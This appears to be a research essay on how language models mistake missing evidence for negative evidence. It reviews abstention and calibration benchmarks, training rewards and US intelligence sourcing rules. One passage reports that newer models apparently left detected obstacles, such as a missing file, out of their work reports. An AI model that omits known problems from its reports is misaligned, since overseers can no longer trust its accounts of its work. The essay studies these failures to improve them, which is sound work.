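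Over-closure is answering "no" when the evidence only justifies "unknown", the mistake that analysts made about Iraq in 1990. With no special prompt, Qwen3.5-9B made this error in 37% of "unknown" cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 41% and Gemma-4-12B in 76%. The opposite error, answering "unknown" when the file justified "no", was less common, at 22%, 12% and 1% respectively.

These models are small, and larger ones may do better. But the test also gave them hints that an analyst would not normally get. Even the plainest prompt asked whether the absence justified a negative answer and offered "unknown" as one of two choices. Someone who only asks whether the conference published such a paper gives neither hint.

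The error rates would also do more harm outside the benchmark, where probably far fewer than half of the files are complete. Suppose an analyst asks Haiku 100 such questions and only ten of the files are complete. Haiku would answer "no" about nine times on the complete files and 37 times on the other 90. Four out of five of its "no" answers would then be unjustified, though some might still be true.

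### Stated and implied coverage

How the text indicates what it covers makes a big difference. The table shows how often Haiku got both versions of a pair right when one source was complete and the other partial.

| How the text conveys coverage | No special prompt | Rule explained, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| States it outright | 38% | 100% |
| Paraphrases it, as in "the official registry" | 30% | 99% |
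| Implies it by the type of source | 9% | 15% |
| Mentions a complete source that doesn't settle the question | 27% | 76% |

With the rule and room to reason, Haiku handled plain statements about coverage almost perfectly. The other two models also got at least 94% of those pairs right under the same prompt. Adding a line such as "20 patrols passed the site" to a file can therefore help, provided that the model also has instructions on how to use it.

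Without such a line, the models usually failed to recognise that a source was incomplete. Min and colleagues implied incompleteness with four types of source: an activity feed, an update bulletin, a highlights digest and a briefing summary. Under the four main prompts, the three models recognised at most 28% of these cases, and Gemma often recognised none. They were right on 82% to 100% of the matching complete sources, but mainly because they answered "no" to nearly everything. Even if the phrase "update bulletin" leaves the coverage unclear, the right answer is still "unknown".

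An intelligence file consists largely of sources like these. A briefing summary or a feed of recent reports rarely includes a warning that it is incomplete, because its usual readers already know this.

### Prompts that trade one error for another

Min and colleagues tried several ways to make the models more careful. In each cell below, the first figure is the rate of unjustified "no" answers and the second is the rate of unnecessary "unknown" answers.

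| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special prompt | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| Rule explained | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule and step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule and "unknown" if in doubt | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| Rule and a second check | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |

Explaining the rule improved overall accuracy for all three models, and reasoning improved it further. The more cautious prompts mostly shifted the balance between answering "no" and giving no definite answer. When Qwen checked its first answer, it gave far fewer unjustified "no" answers but gave no definite answer on 42% of the complete files. The same check made Gemma more likely to answer "no" than it was with the rule alone.

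Qwen's second check also produced the best score on implied gaps, 58%, but Qwen answered "unknown" on 46% of the matching complete sources as well. It was answering "unknown" more often in general, and still hardly distinguished digests from indexes.

To find where the reasoning went wrong, Min and colleagues also had each model write down the scope of the question, the coverage of the evidence and a verdict. The first mistake in wrong answers was most often in the description of coverage (45% of wrong answers for Haiku, 50% for Qwen and 72% for Gemma). Adding step-by-step reasoning to this written breakdown did not reliably help. Mentioning a complete source in the text as a distraction made Haiku 37 points worse at recognising partial evidence and Gemma 20 points better.

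The invented files could have exaggerated the problem, so Min and colleagues built a second test from real conference proceedings and drug labels. On the proceedings, Haiku with the rule and reasoning correctly answered "no" every time it had the full indexes. It recognised the gap 98% of the time when it had a complete index of only one of the two collections, but only 28% of the time when it had a selection of titles from both.

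With the rule alone, Qwen answered "unknown" on all the proceedings, whether or not they were complete, and Gemma answered "no" on nearly all of them. Qwen would therefore have scored perfectly on a test that used only incomplete files.

### Gaps that leave no mark

A model needs some knowledge of digests to recognise that one is incomplete. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) removed that need by giving models both the complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted. The models only had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed software changes.

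Models were scored by F1, which is high only when both recall and precision are high. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71%, and GPT-4o averaged 42%. No model scored above 40% on the software changes. Three of the models were also tested on finding lines that the experimenters had inserted instead of deleted. They scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86% on the software changes, far above their scores for deletions.

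Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. The model can attend to an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves nothing in the copy to attend to. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marker also shows the model where to look, much as a blank cell in a survey spreadsheet shows where an answer is missing.

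AbsenceBench is a poor guide to how well today's systems compare documents, because the models it tested date from early 2025 or before, and an AI analyst with ordinary software could compare the two versions line by line without error. This requires a complete copy, which an analyst of a secret programme never has. The benchmark's more lasting result is that marking a gap makes it much easier to find.

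### When the file has no answer

Most other tests measure what a model does when its documents do not answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a file sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer. They found that adding documents made models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed.

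Some of that fall is appropriate, because the documents did answer many of the questions. But in one of the three question sets, more than half of the files were insufficient. With insufficient files, the models often gave wrong answers instead of declining, but they were also right 35% to 62% of the time, partly from memory and partly by luck, so a rule that made them decline whenever the file was insufficient would lose many correct answers. That loss might be acceptable in an intelligence assessment, since a reader can't tell a remembered fact from a guess.

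More capable models are not necessarily better at declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Among Llama models, size made almost no difference. Two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they came from. They often expressed uncertainty while reasoning, then invented the missing detail and gave a definite answer.

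That test used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and o1. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, August 2026), a clinical study, included the newer GPT-5, and its results seem at first to be similar. The study took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%.

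GPT-5's average confidence, however, was 69%, down from 81% on the original questions, and it gave a wrong answer with high confidence in 19% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. The test is also a flawed measure of whether models notice missing evidence, because the questions still included all the clinical facts. A doctor would say that the right answer was not on the list, but the models did not have that option.

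In another part of the study, Tahermazandarani and colleagues left the questions intact but warned the models that some information might be missing. Average confidence fell by at most about four percentage points, which they interpret as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But a model that ignored the warning was arguably right, because nothing was missing and accuracy barely changed. A better test would pair true warnings with false ones, as CROWN-QA pairs partial sources with complete ones.

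### Questions that the file answers in part

An analyst's file usually answers some parts of a question and not others. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) scored each part separately in a pilot with 30 cases. In one case, a family moving to Britain asks whether it must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the payment covers relatives. One version of the reference material answers the first and third parts but leaves out what the payment buys. An analyst could easily assume, without support from the material, that healthcare is free for everyone.

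Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim about 71% of the parts that its material did not cover. Llama 3.1 8B, an older and smaller model, did so for 90%. Mohammadi then added an instruction to answer only from the material and to point out any part it did not cover. Haiku's rate fell to zero and Llama's to 6%, but Llama also began to leave out 7% of the answers that its material did contain.

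The remaining errors were harder to see. The material might say that many job sites prohibit bots, and the answer would be a flat "no". Another answer turned "most programmes require 6.5" into a fixed requirement. Leaving out "many" or "most" removes the only sign that there are exceptions. When Haiku judged its own answers to covered parts, it found an added claim of this sort in only 2%. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one in 17% of the same answers. Mohammadi's own labels agreed with Sonnet's on only 22 of 30 parts, so the true rate is uncertain.

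An instruction to use only the evidence provided stopped Haiku's gap-filling here, but Haiku did badly on implied gaps in CROWN-QA, where the prompts gave the same instruction. This is probably because Mohammadi's material contained nothing about the missing part, so staying within it meant saying nothing. A list of conference titles, by contrast, is about the subject of the question, so "no" can look like an answer the list supports. Telling a model to use only its file therefore protects against invention, but much less against a file that covers only part of its subject.

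### Noticing a gap and acting on it

*Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) offers a general explanation for such failures, based on the work of the psychologist Klaus Fiedler. He argued that people use the information in front of them quite accurately but are "almost blind" to its history and validity. On this view, a language model can describe a biased sample correctly and still mislead, because it treats the sample as representative.

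Scholten and colleagues attribute this to the lack of two processes: monitoring, which means keeping track of features that affect how reliable an output is, such as where the information came from, and control, which means using that information to change the output. They argue that this lack produces five symptoms. They regard three as well documented: relying on invalid information, being swayed by repetition, and neglecting base rates. The other two, deciding by frequency and drawing the wrong statistical conclusions from grouped data, are still mainly predictions.

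The CROWN-QA results fit the point about monitoring. The models read the titles correctly but mostly ignored what "highlights digest" implied about their selection. Their first error was usually in describing coverage.

Other results conflict with the claim that models lack both monitoring and control. The reasoning models in AbstentionBench often expressed doubt before giving a definite answer, so they had noticed that something was wrong. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally recognise when a problem has no solution but fail to decline it. In these cases, control failed even though monitoring worked. Control can also be present but unused, as Mohammadi showed by bringing it out with one added instruction.

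Asking which process failed is therefore more useful than saying that models lack both. A model that has noticed a gap may need only an instruction to report it. If it hasn't noticed the gap, the same instruction will produce either nothing or a general caution, as Qwen's second check did. But the theory is broad enough to fit most errors after the fact. AbsenceBench offers a simpler explanation, based on how attention works, that doesn't require a theory of self-monitoring.

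None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026 and reported that, in two tests, they failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. An agent that tries to open a missing file normally gets an error message, so these models had probably detected the gap and left it out of their reports. If so, this was a failure of control, and a log of failed file requests would reveal the gap whatever the model wrote.

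The frontier models that Phukan and colleagues tested showed the other failure. They often did not check whether the person they recommended was still alive, and they received no error message indicating that their information was out of date. These more capable models still had the problem, although they had the tools and skill to solve it.

### A file that seems to contain the answer

In nearly all of these tests, the answer is missing from the file. CROWN-QA excludes any file that contains positive evidence, AbstentionBench uses questions that cannot be answered as asked, and Mohammadi removes the relevant passage. An analyst with six positive patrol reports has a different problem, because the file seems to answer the question but lacks the evidence that would change the answer.

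Joren and colleagues call a file sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, and they explicitly allow that answer to be wrong. The six patrol reports would be sufficient because they support the answer "active". A model could therefore score perfectly on a test of sufficiency and still be misled by the officer who threw the other reports away.

The highlights digest in CROWN-QA is a partial exception, because its name hints at how somebody chose the titles. Models did poorly on such sources, which is a reason for pessimism about unrepresentative files. However, a model reading the digest only has to withhold a "no", whereas an analyst reading the patrol file has to doubt a "yes" that every document supports.

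Nobody seems to have tested directly whether models allow for biased selection of evidence when the file appears to answer a question that has a correct answer. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes a question that the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel used in 1979 to show that people neglect sample size. That failing is related to overlooking biased selection but distinct from it, since large samples can be biased too.

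The experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.8 searched a slanted collection, comes closer. Warning the model that its sources might be unbalanced had less effect than Enke's hint had on people. But Enke's participants knew the exact rule and could calculate the correction, while the model had no way to tell how far its documents were from a fair sample. The questions also had no correct answers, so the results can't show how large the correction should have been.

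Enke's task would be easy to adapt. In one version, a model would see 150, 110, 150 and 110 with a full explanation of the computer's rule. An estimate near 110 would show that the model can correct for a filter it knows about, and many current models are probably good enough at mathematics to succeed. In a second version, the model would be told only that the computer is more likely to show certain numbers. In a third, it would see only the four numbers and, like most analysts, would not be told that anything was missing. It could not work out the correction, but it could ask how many numbers there were and how the computer chose which ones to show. The test would also need rounds in which the computer shows all six numbers and the model knows it, to catch a model that asks the same questions every time.

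## Training models to report gaps

Models often guess because their training rewards guessing. In the patrol example, when wrong answers weren't penalised, an analyst with a 53% belief scored better by answering "active" than by asking for the number of patrols. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that the same holds for all grading that marks answers only as right or wrong. If a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn none, even an answer with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined grade answers this way. Under such grading, a model with search tools still scores better on average by guessing whenever its search finds nothing conclusive.

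Human raters can strengthen the incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model trained on their ratings learns to sound confident.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers, and deducting points for mistakes accordingly. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect to score

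p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. The analyst with a 53% belief should therefore answer at t = 0.5 and decline at 0.75 and 0.9.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule, in which a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. It cautions that such a rule gives the model an incentive to decline but doesn't ensure that the model estimates its chance of being right accurately.

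The instructions need to state the threshold, because training with one fixed penalty for wrong answers produces one fixed level of caution. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier method, TruthRL, used a penalty of 1, which suits a threshold of 50%, and another method trained a separate model for each penalty. A model that can follow a stated threshold could guess freely for an analyst who wants ideas and be more cautious when a commander asks for targets.

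Trainers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence. The term after the minus sign is the Brier score for a single answer. The expected reward is highest when q equals p, the true probability that the answer is correct, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability as its confidence. An analyst who answers "active" with 53% confidence, and is right 53% of the time, receives an average reward of 0.28. Giving the same answers with 98% confidence reduces the average to 0.08.

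Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 questions, each of which required two particular paragraphs and came with a file of eight. A third of the files included both required paragraphs, a third included one and a third included neither. When rewarded only for correctness, the model answered 63% of test questions correctly, but its stated confidence was off by an average of 37 percentage points. With the confidence reward, it answered 62% correctly and its stated confidence was off by 3 points.

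The choice of confidence measure matters too. *CalibraRL* (2026), a method for models that answer from supplied documents, measures a model's confidence by the probabilities it assigns to its own words. Damani and colleagues tried a similar measure and found it off by 36 points. They explain that a model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so by the time it writes the answer, it assigns those words probabilities close to 1.

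### Instructions and checks without training

Instructing a model to abstain takes less work than training it to, and can work well when the answer is simply absent. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models the same questions with different sets of five passages, and told them to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. When none of the passages contained the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the questions.

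Setiawan then took a passage that did contain the answer and replaced that answer with a wrong one, which none of the other four passages contradicted. For example, a passage about who sang a song named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. With the same instruction, the models now answered 42% of the questions on average, and 63% of those responses repeated the planted answer. When asked to reason step by step about whether the passages were sufficient, the models still answered 38% of the questions.

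A stricter check had each model answer again from memory, without the passages, and abstain if it confidently gave a different answer. The share of misleading files the models answered fell to 13%, but they also abstained on half the questions they had previously answered correctly from good passages. A version that used a separate model to look for contradictions did about as well on misleading files and lost fewer of the correct answers (31%).

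Setiawan attributes this to the instruction, which has the model check whether the file contains enough information, not whether that information is correct. The six patrol reports are all genuine, unlike a forged passage, but in both cases the file seems to contain the answer. Comparing the file with the model's memory wouldn't help with the patrol reports, because the model has no memory of that site.

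In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) ask a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, what information is missing from a file. The model answers five times, and software picks the answer most similar to the others. GPT-4o then looks for that information in the file, and the file counts as sufficient if the information is there. This check matters because models also invent gaps. In one example, the file said that Metallica's 2004 earnings had risen to $43.1 million thanks to a tour, and the model judged the file sufficient in one run and insufficient in another.

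On questions about BBC articles, many of which require inference, the method correctly judged whether the evidence was sufficient 79% of the time, compared with 64% and 67% for two simpler prompts. On FaithEval, where every file tested lacked the answer, it scored 58%, while the better of the simpler prompts scored 78%. The method had accepted reasonable inferences as answers, but these did not count as answers under FaithEval. Requiring an explicit statement raised its score to 90%, though a method that rejected every file would have scored 100%. An agency would have to decide how much inference to allow before it could use such a check.

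### Models that notice a gap and answer anyway

Some of the reasoning models described earlier expressed doubt and then gave a definite answer. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often this happens. They gave two models questions with a necessary fact missing and had another model judge whether the reasoning mentioned the problem. Before extra training, both models noticed the gap in about half of the questions but declined to answer in only a fifth of all cases.

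They then trained the models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Their method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model write a verdict on whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and stop if the verdict is "unanswerable". The main rewards are one point each for following the format, acting consistently with the verdict, and giving a correct answer or a justified refusal. The model loses a point for refusing an answerable question. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of gaps the model noticed and the second is the share of questions it declined to answer.

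| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% / 19% | 53% / 21% |
| Instruction to check for missing information | 57% / 53% | 73% / 66% |
| Reinforcement learning without the verdict | 65% / 53% | 69% / 64% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 89% / 89% | 73% / 72% |

After this training, both models almost always acted on the gaps they noticed. Their responses to these questions also became much shorter. DeepSeek's fell from about 2,600 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 350, so it had less room to invent the missing fact.

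However, the Qwen model detected no more gaps after the full training than with a simple instruction. It still missed 27% of them, and a rule about acting on a verdict can't help when the verdict is wrong. Each version was trained only once, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

### Rewards for naming what is missing

A refusal is more useful if it tells the reader what to look for. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to decline questions it can't answer and say what is missing. One of their questions defines x and asks for x² + y without defining y. A good response declines to answer and points out that y is undefined.

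About 30% of the reinforcement learning questions were unanswerable. On these, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, and a correct description of the missing information earned another 0.7. A second small model compared each description with a reference. On answerable questions, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned nothing, and "I don't know" lost 1 point.

These rewards affect how confident the model must be that a question is unanswerable before it declines. Suppose it would answer 60% of answerable questions correctly. If it can describe the gap, declining has the higher expected reward once its confidence reaches 62%. If it can't, its confidence must exceed 84%. The rewards therefore favour refusals that come with a reason. They don't encourage the model to say that an answerable question is too hard, because a wrong answer carries no penalty and "I don't know" loses a point.

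After training, the model refused 68% of unanswerable questions, up from 9%, on a test built largely from the same sources as the training data. It correctly described the gap in 55% of unanswerable questions, up from less than 1%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model without this training, scored 47%.

Most of the skill at describing gaps came from 4,600 worked examples that the model was trained on before reinforcement learning. It described only 8.5% of gaps correctly without those examples, but still described 50% without the extra 0.7 points. Size also helped, since Qwen2.5-32B described 60% with five worked examples in its prompt and no further training, which is better than the specially trained small model.

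*EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested explained refusals in a working business system. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, has an assistant that passes merchants' requests to smaller specialised models. One merchant asked for customers who might want to buy shoes wholesale. The old model searched for a tag containing "wholesale", and the assistant reported that there were no such customers. This was over-closure, because nobody had recorded who wanted to buy wholesale. The retrained model replied that the request was ambiguous and asked what would indicate that a customer might want to buy wholesale.

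Xie and colleagues trained the specialised models on about 13,900 requests, of which 8% called for a refusal with one of four reasons: an ambiguous request, missing input, a missing capability, or a request sent to the wrong model. Correct responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Just describing the four reasons in the prompt gave 70.5%.

Experts who checked 2,000 real requests agreed with 93% of the models' refusals, but the models refused only 70% of the requests that called for a refusal. They may have missed the rest partly because they saw few doubtful cases in training. Xie and colleagues added a refusal to the training data only when four AI judges agreed on the reason. This filter introduced selection bias, but it also kept out many wrong labels.

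The gaps in the Shopify system were in what merchants asked for or what the software could do, rather than in a file of evidence, but the reasons for reporting gaps would also apply to an AI analyst that works with other systems. A search agent or a collection manager can work out what to do next from "The number of patrols is missing", but not from "I don't know".

### Answers that come from memory

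A model may also fail to report a gap because it fills the gap with something it learned in training. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by changing the names in a file. An answer that comes from the file should stay the same apart from the new names. In one example, the question was what position Gareth Bale played in his final season, and the passage said only that he had spent much of his career as a winger. The model consistently answered "winger". When the file was rewritten with three different invented names for Bale, the model answered "winger" for one and replied that the file didn't contain the answer for the other two. The method withholds an answer unless at least two of the three renamed files produce a matching one, so it withheld this one.

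GPT-5.1 declined to answer only 5% of FaithEval questions with no special method, and 70% with Twin Worlds. With Twin Worlds, it still declined less than 1% of the questions in two other tests whose files usually contained the answer. Asking a model to rate whether each file was sufficient led it to decline 71% of FaithEval questions, but also half of the questions in one of those other tests. Twin Worlds requires no training, but it needs three extra runs per question. GPT-5.1 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may rely less on memory.

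The method would be useful against outdated beliefs, such as who runs a ministry, but it would not reveal that the officer forwards only positive reports. If software renames the site in all six reports, they still support the answer "active", because that answer comes entirely from a file that omits any negative reports.

### Needless refusals, lost accuracy and weak transfer

Training a model to decline questions makes it decline some that it could have answered. How many depends largely on the penalty for needless refusals. With the penalty, Liang and colleagues' model said "I don't know" to 20% of answerable questions, about the same as before training. Without it, the model did so for 36%, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 57% to 46%. When they trained the same model without unanswerable questions, its accuracy rose to 67.5%, but it declined only 4% of unanswerable questions.

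Judge-Then-Solve reduced correct answers on answerable questions from 92% to 87% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93% for the Qwen model. Whether the training is worth this loss depends on how often files are incomplete. Suppose an agency asks the DeepSeek model 100 questions. If the files for 50 of them lack a necessary fact, the training prevents about 35 unsupported answers and loses two or three correct ones. If the files for only two of them lack a necessary fact, it prevents one or two unsupported answers and loses about five correct ones. An agency that trains a model on files with many gaps and then uses it on nearly complete ones could be worse off.

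What a model learns about one kind of gap may not carry over to another. The stated confidence of Damani and colleagues' model was off by 3 points on the kind of question used in training and by 21 points on six other sets of questions, which was still much better than the 46 points after ordinary training. Liang and colleagues' model refused 59 points more often after training, but only 10 points more often on one unfamiliar test and 9 on another, although it had already declined 82% of the questions on the second test before training. More encouragingly, Gu and colleagues trained mainly on mathematics and saw large gains on a combined test that also covered history and medical diagnosis.

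None of these tests measures whether the training helps with a file that lacks the evidence against its own apparent answer.

### High confidence in a filtered file

All these rewards for caution work only if the model has some reason to doubt its answer. Taken at face value, the six patrol reports make the site 98% likely to be active. An analyst who believes this should answer "active" even if a wrong answer loses 9 points, because the expected gain is about 0.85 points. But if files like this come from officers who forward only positive reports, that answer is right only 53% of the time and loses 3.7 points on average. The penalty deters the analyst from giving it only if the analyst knows that such files are often misleading.

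A model can learn this only if its training includes such files and scores its answers against the full record. If every training file were complete, six positive reports would mean there had been six patrols. "Active" would be correct 98% of the time, and the confidence reward would train the model to report 98% confidence. The model would be calibrated in training but badly overconfident on the officer's reports.

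Training a model on filtered files also requires scoring its answers against information from outside those files. A human rater or AI judge who reads only the same six reports will agree that the site is active and reward the model's mistake. Training on such ratings could make the model more confident in the cases where the filter misled it.

The proportion of filtered files in training also matters. Suppose that, among training files with six positive reports and nothing else, one in ten has been through the officer's filter. "Active" is then correct about 94% of the time, so the model learns to give it a 94% probability. If eight in ten such files at a real agency are filtered, "active" is correct only 62% of the time. Better scoring rules can't fix this, because the error comes from the mix of training files.

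### A proposal for matched files

None of the training methods above uses matched pairs of complete and filtered files. Damani and colleagues come closest, because they removed necessary paragraphs and still scored the model against the original answer. But they gave the model no credit for naming the gap, and they chose which paragraphs to remove by whether the question required them, not by which answer they supported. Min and colleagues built matched pairs for CROWN-QA, but for testing rather than training. The following design is a proposal that has not been tested.

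The training would start with questions for which a full record exists. That record could be a systematic review with all its studies, a fully labelled legal archive, or a simulation like the patrols. Software would then produce several versions of each file. The table shows how this could work for the patrols.

| What the model receives | Good response |
|---|---|
| All 20 reports, six of them positive, and a note that there were 20 patrols | Inactive, 97.5% likely; no gap |
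| Ten reports, three of them positive, and a note that a faulty radio lost the other half at random | Inactive, 86% likely; the loss adds uncertainty but favours neither answer |
| Six positive reports and a note that the officer forwards only positive ones | Active, 53% likely; 14 or more patrols would reverse the answer |
| Six positive reports and a note that there were six patrols | Active, 98% likely; no gap |
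| Six positive reports and no note | Ask how many patrols there were and who chose the reports |

The reward could add three terms to the one that Damani and colleagues used:

reward = c − (q − c)² + a × (gap named correctly) + b × (effect on the conclusion correct) − d × (gap reported in a complete file)

Each phrase in brackets equals 1 if true and 0 if false, and a, b and d are weights. Because software removed the documents, there is an exact list of what is missing. A second model could compare the analyst's description with that list, much as in Abstain-R1.

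The weight d has to be large enough to discourage a standard warning on every file. Suppose a share f of the files is incomplete, and the standard warning earns a but is too vague to earn b. Using it on every file then gains f × a and loses (1 − f) × d per file on average, so the losses outweigh the gains when d is greater than a × f/(1 − f). If half of the files are incomplete, d has to exceed a, and if 80% are incomplete, it has to exceed 4a.

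The test files should also be filtered in ways that never appeared in training. For example, a model trained on files without negative reports could be tested on files that lack one language, region or year.

Without the notes, a file from six patrols and a filtered file from 20 may contain the same six reports, and no reward can teach a model to tell them apart. For such files, the training should let the model ask a question before it answers, such as how many patrols there were. Suppose the officer has filtered the reports and, as before, any number of patrols from 6 to 20 is equally likely in advance. Knowing the number would raise the analyst's chance of being right from 53% to 82%, and the expected confidence reward from 0.28 to about 0.70. If the penalty for asking were less than about 0.4 points, a model could learn to ask even without a bonus for naming the gap.

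The design has two weaknesses. Software removes documents according to simple rules, while habit, secrecy, deadlines and chance all affect what is missing from real evidence. The "full" record is also only as complete as the archive it comes from. A review that includes every published study still lacks the unpublished ones, so training on it could teach a model that published studies are all there is. Simulations avoid the second problem, but they are less like real intelligence files.

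### Gaps that leave no trace

Some gaps leave signs in the file itself. For example, an e-mail might mention a missing attachment, a numbered series might jump from report 4 to report 9, or weekly summaries might be missing for all of March. Training could make a model better at checking for such signs.

Other gaps leave no sign. Kalai and colleagues set aside a related problem in their theory of errors, where an answer depends on hidden context and so can't be judged from the question and response alone. In a filtered file, that context includes how the evidence was chosen, which a person or another system has to supply. The table lists what might help in some of the cases discussed earlier.

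| Missing evidence | Information that could expose the gap |
|---|---|
| Patrol reports of no activity | The number of patrols |
| A document that ranks below a search's cut-off | The query, the cut-off and a random sample of what fell below it |
| The 2019 note about the Minab school | A list of the tools that the target database doesn't include |
| Calls between lower-ranking Hamas commanders | A list of whose communications Unit 8200 monitored |
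| Trials that nobody published | A registry of trials at their start |
| India's hidden test preparations | A warning that India had learned in 1995 what the satellites could see |

Most of these are counts, lists and logs that an organisation could attach to a file without revealing what any missing document contained. Some would still be sensitive. A list of monitored telephones, for example, is among an agency's most closely guarded secrets. The agency could instead give the model a more general statement, such as "coverage of commanders below battalion level is poor".

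The Indian case is harder because a log of satellite passes would have overstated the coverage. Only someone who suspected that India was hiding its preparations could have added the warning. A model might raise that possibility if it were trained on files in which an opponent knew how the evidence was collected.

Information about how the evidence was collected can be filtered too. An officer who throws away reports of no activity may also leave those patrols out of the patrol count. A safer figure would come from someone with no stake in the answer, such as the clerk who records when vehicles leave the base.

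## Whether people act on a reported gap

Suppose an AI analyst with the six positive patrol reports writes that it needs the number of patrols. This helps only if someone reads it, believes it and can get the number from the clerk who logs the vehicles. If each of these happens 60% of the time, the number arrives in about 22% of cases (0.6³). Training a model to report more gaps doesn't raise that percentage.

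### What American analysts already have to disclose

American intelligence agencies share one set of rules for analysis, Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, signed the current directive in January 2015 and has amended it since. The director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to the government web page *IC Analytic Standards*.

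Under Directive 203, analysts should describe how complete and how old their sources are, and whether anyone may be deceiving them. They should list gaps in their knowledge as causes of uncertainty. If an assumption fills an important gap, they should state it and explain what would change if it were wrong. The 2002 estimate that Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical weapons would have needed such a statement.

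ODNI also sets the terms analysts use for probabilities. An analyst who took the six patrol reports at face value would call the site "almost certainly" active (95% to 99%). One who allowed for the officer's habit would write "roughly even chance" (45% to 55%). Analysts who also state their confidence in a judgement must do so in a separate sentence. This keeps confidence distinct from probability, but a busy reader may remember the probability and forget the gap in the evidence behind it.

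The rules on filling gaps are less specific. Analytic offices should identify critical gaps and work with collectors on them, but a report doesn't have to name anyone who could supply the missing information. Analysts also can't use a gap as an excuse for having no opinion, because they "should not avoid difficult judgments" to reduce the risk of being wrong.

A companion directive, number 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add an endnote for every source on which a specific judgement depends. ODNI also strongly encourages a source summary statement, which assesses the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together and identifies those that meaningfully corroborate one another. An accurate summary of the sources on Iraq's mobile laboratories would have shown that nearly all the reports came from one man.

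These citations show only the sources analysts used. Analysts are not allowed to add optional background citations just to show how widely they searched. They could describe the search in the source summary, but no rule requires this, so a search that found nothing can go unmentioned in the report. In a crisis, an agency can send a report without full sourcing and supply the rest of the sourcing up to 30 days later, when the reader may already have acted.

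### What the AI directive adds

Under ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), intelligence staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge or reject the AI's findings. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. They must also keep AI outputs traceable to their inputs as far as is practical, and design AI so that staff can follow Directives 203 and 206.

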